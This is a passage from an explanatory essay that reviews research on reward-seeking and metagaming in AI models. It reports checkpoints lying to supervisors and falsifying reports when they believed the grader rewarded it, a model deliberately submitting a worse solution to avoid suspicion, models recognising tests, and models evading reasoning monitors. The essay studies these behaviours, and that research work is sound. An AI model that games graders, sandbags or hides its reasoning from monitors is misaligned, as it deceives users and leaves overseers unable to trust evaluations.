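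Other companies' training may not have this effect. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), which Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya wrote for OpenAI, describes part of the reinforcement learning used to train o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. They ran some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests on versions of the model from that part of training and found no misaligned behaviour. But those versions had rarely succeeded in cheating during training, so they may have had too little practice at it to become misaligned.

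### Setting the grader against someone else

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measure reward-seeking by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader, but they found that changing this belief alone was not enough.

Suppose a model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, to ordinary loops. If it starts writing comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users probably like them too. The researchers saw this kind of inference in an early experiment. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents describing an invented European law that favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law and started writing comprehensions.

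They therefore set the grader against another authority. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other copy learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't − rate of comprehensions when users prefer them and the grader doesn't

If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and a model that ignored both would have a gap of about zero.

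Percentage points can understate a strong preference when a model already does something nearly all the time. To compare different habits, the researchers therefore also use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). A rise from 50% to 75% triples the odds, from 1 to 3. A rise from 90% to about 96.4% also triples them, from 9 to 27. Both raise the log-odds by about 1.1, although the first is a rise of 25 percentage points and the second of about 6.

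Each belief requires about 4,600 synthetic documents, such as company memos, news articles and training manuals, so each copy trains on about 9,200. The documents describe what an authority prefers but never show an AI acting on that preference, because the model might otherwise imitate the AI in the documents. The authorities are the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the invented European law. The law serves as a control because a coding model has little reason to care about it. The preferences concern three style choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should handle errors gracefully or stop at once.

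The researchers also tried putting the grader's preference in the prompt, and some of the results show why they wanted another method. One model sided with the users and would have seemed loyal to them from its choice alone, but it wrote in its reasoning that it did so because it expected graders to approve.

### What changed as o3 trained

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3 from the reinforcement learning meant to make it more capable. None had received any safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The team trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions per pair, and then tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

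The later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly than the early ones did, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the gaps stayed small or changed comparatively little. A general increase in obedience to any authority wouldn't produce this pattern. Højmark and colleagues also checked whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, which would enlarge any existing preference for the grader, but found that neither this nor several other explanations accounted for the rise. The rise was clear on short Python problems, but the evidence was mixed on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

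The team then tested honesty instead of style. In one test, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish a coding task, but it can get the access it needs only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
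|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint mostly lied when the leadership wanted honesty and mostly told the truth when the leadership wanted the task finished, so it took the grader's side both times. Neither a fixed preference for honesty nor one for finishing the task would explain this. The checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to lie. Learning that the grader valued honesty changed its behaviour.

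In one transcript, which the researchers chose for its clarity, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass, made the promise, and broke it. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid a penalty only by falsifying figures in a report to regulators. The two beliefs had a large effect on the late checkpoint's behaviour but little on the early one's.

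These results are the best evidence so far for the learned-motive claim, if that motive is reward-seeking in the broad sense. They count against the definitional claim, because the early checkpoint had also gone through reinforcement learning and its beliefs about the grader affected it much less. They don't show whether the reward-seeking was terminal or instrumental, since the measure covers both.

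### Checking the measure on models with known motives

To test whether the gap measures what it should, the team trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader, for instance, had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour when the documents set the grader against users.

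The method did less well with the version that was supposed to please users. On three of the four sets of tasks, that version came out leaning slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues say this is because its training had to overcome the original model's lean towards the grader. They may be right, since the training had at least moved the gap towards users. But the result means that a change in a model's gap is more informative than whether the gap is positive or negative.

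A harder test used two models that Redwood Research had trained. Both had learned to cheat on coding tasks by changing the test files. If they had learned only that trick, a grader's preference for comprehensions should not have affected their behavior.

| Model | Average grader gap before it learned to cheat | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

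The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so the training seems to have taught them a more general interest in graders. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster and more openly than Kimi did, which matches the sizes of the two changes. The first row also shows that publicly available models can lean towards the grader too, because OpenAI had released the unmodified gpt-oss-120b.

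The method has several weaknesses. The researchers had to adjust it many times before it worked reliably, so if someone applied it to a new model and found no gap, they couldn't tell whether the model was indifferent to graders or hadn't absorbed the documents. The rise during training was seen in one run of one family of models, and most of the tasks were short. The method also works only if the model believes the documents, and a more capable model might recognise them as false and hide its real preferences.

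### Odd and even numbers

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler experiment that comes closer to the choice in Turner's definition. The user asks o3 for an odd or an even number, and extra data in the prompt hints that a grader rewards the opposite. Late checkpoints from the same run followed the hint more often than early checkpoints or the o3 that OpenAI released did.

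A hint that obvious might look like part of the instructions, so the experimenters tested this by changing its label. The model increasingly followed the hint when the label was "score" or "grade", but not when it was "cost" or "loss", where lower is better. When they wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, the late checkpoint decoded it in its reasoning and followed it anyway. It sometimes followed the hint even when told in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned, or that a person would review its reasoning if it did. It sometimes concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

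Readers disagreed about the motive. One argued that a schemer, or a system that wanted to influence its own deployment, would avoid such a crude cheat because it would reveal that something was wrong, so the model was probably close to a reward-on-the-episode seeker. Another replied that training had never punished the model for looking misaligned. A schemer might also reckon, correctly, that no company would pay to retrain a model because it had given the wrong kind of number. If so, a schemer would lose nothing by taking the reward, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model was a schemer or a reward seeker.

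The model's reasoning didn't settle the matter either, because almost any question that touched on reward led it to speculate at length about what the experimenters wanted, and what they wanted the model to think they wanted. The honest tests that Mallen proposed would also work poorly on a model this ready to doubt what it was told.

### Metagaming

In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to decide what a character does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya borrow the word for a model's "reasoning about feedback or oversight mechanisms outside of the narrative of the scenario". For example, the checkpoint in the regulatory test was supposed to be filing a report, but its reasoning included speculation about whether a language model would score the report on how believable it sounded.

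Metagaming became more common during the o3 training run. On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model remarked that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. That share stayed at zero on ability tests, but metagaming in the wider sense increased on both kinds of test. It increased even where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase. Later checkpoints also searched their environments for a grader more often.

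OpenAI's later alignment training had very different effects in different tests:

| Test | Metagaming before and after | Misaligned actions before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a regulatory report | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |
| Deliberately underperforming to avoid restrictions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

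The first row looks like a success, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't tell whether the model had learned to be honest for better reasons or had stopped writing about oversight. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. They confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

A model that writes about reward may not want it. Many of these passages fit the harmless readings Turner lists, such as loose language and repetition of what models have read about AI. The vocabulary is also unreliable. As training went on, the o3 checkpoints increasingly used words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was overseeing them. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5, wrote "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing, whether or not Redwood Research was involved.

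A model can also think about the grader and then do what it would have done anyway. In one test, a model answered a private survey about its wish for power and then had to give a copy of its answers to a safety board. Over the run, it thought more and more often about what the test might reward, but it falsified the copy about as often at the end as at the beginning.

Models can also pursue a grader's approval without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues ran their own tests for reward-seeking on two o3 checkpoints. They found written reasoning about graders in 30–32% of transcripts, but actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Counting remarks about reward can therefore overestimate or underestimate how much reward guides a model.

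### Looking inside the models

Because written reasoning is an uncertain guide, Anthropic also looks for signs of grader awareness in the network's internal activity. In training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of this activity found such signs about 5% of the time even when neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it published a *System Card* (2026), a report on the models' abilities and risks. Anthropic used tools that translate internal activity into text, and checked the results with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on that activity. It found that unwritten awareness of a grader was common in some coding environments, especially those that were easy to exploit. Most of the time, this seemed to be only a passive belief that someone would grade the work, but sometimes the model seemed to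 be acting deliberately to satisfy a grader.

Anthropic's researchers then suppressed the internal signal while the model worked. The model earned less reward and showed fewer of the habits that the researchers thought graders encouraged. This is direct evidence that representing a grader can affect what a model does, which is part of what Højmark and colleagues mean by reward-seeking. But the habits mostly concerned style and presentation, and the researchers saw no large increase in misaligned behaviour, which they would have expected if the model's good conduct had depended on thinking about the grader. They also found that the signal was weaker in ordinary use than in the training environments where it was common.

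An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, accessed the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. A system that only wanted the highest score would have submitted the perfect solution. The incident is better evidence that the model was trying not to get caught, though it might have done so to keep the reward for a good score.

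OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes metagaming from "oversight gaming", in which a model acts on its reasoning about oversight and makes the test result misleading. For example, a model might leave a planted password alone because it recognised the trap, so the tester learns little about what it would do with a real one. Written metagaming rose slightly during Astra's training, by an amount that depended on the data. Astra did it more than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in some tests and less in others.

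Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for the same document. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But in 41.1% of samples across Apollo's tests, and 50.6% at the highest level of effort, Astra's reasoning included a statement that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way. Recognising a test doesn't show that a model wants to pass it, but a model that wanted to pass would produce the same low rate.

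Researchers may soon learn less from models' written reasoning than they do now. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is often shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's and leaves out evidence that a monitor would need. Astra is also much better at controlling its written reasoning. When told to reason in a particular way, such as alternating capital and small letters, it succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length attempts, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November 2026. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it shows more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, is better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A future fall in written metagaming could therefore mean only that models have stopped writing it down.

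### Has anyone found a reward optimiser?

Most of these experiments don't offer the choice in Turner's definition, between reward without the task and the task without reward.

| Experiment | What the model chose between | Why it doesn't settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Denison and colleagues | Rewriting its reward function or leaving it alone | It could rewrite the function and still do the task |
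| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Cheating on tests or solving the problem | Honest work could also earn reward |
| Højmark and colleagues, coding style | The grader's preferred style or someone else's | Either style completed the task |
| Højmark and colleagues, promises | Finishing the task by lying or failing honestly | Honesty was always on one side of the choice |
| *A Toy Environment* | The number the user asked for or the one the hint favoured | The reward was only a line in the prompt |

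The promise test comes closest. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise and left the coding task unfinished for the sake of approval. Simple honesty doesn't fully explain this, because the same checkpoint lied 87% of the time when it held the opposite belief. If models made choices like this across many kinds of task, it would be hard to deny that they met the definition.

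Turner's published prediction would still stand, because refuting it would also require the system to interfere with the reward signal. Among these researchers, only Denison and colleagues measured how often a model rewrote its reward function. They found it very rare, even in a model they had deliberately taught to game its tasks, but they ran the experiment in 2024 on a much weaker model than today's.

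The paired documents could test the definition more cleanly. One copy of a model would learn that the grader gives full marks for an empty file while users want a working program, and the other copy would learn the reverse. Neither choice would involve breaking a promise or lying. A model that wanted to do the task would write the program in both cases, while a reward optimiser would hand in the empty file whenever it believed that file would get full marks.
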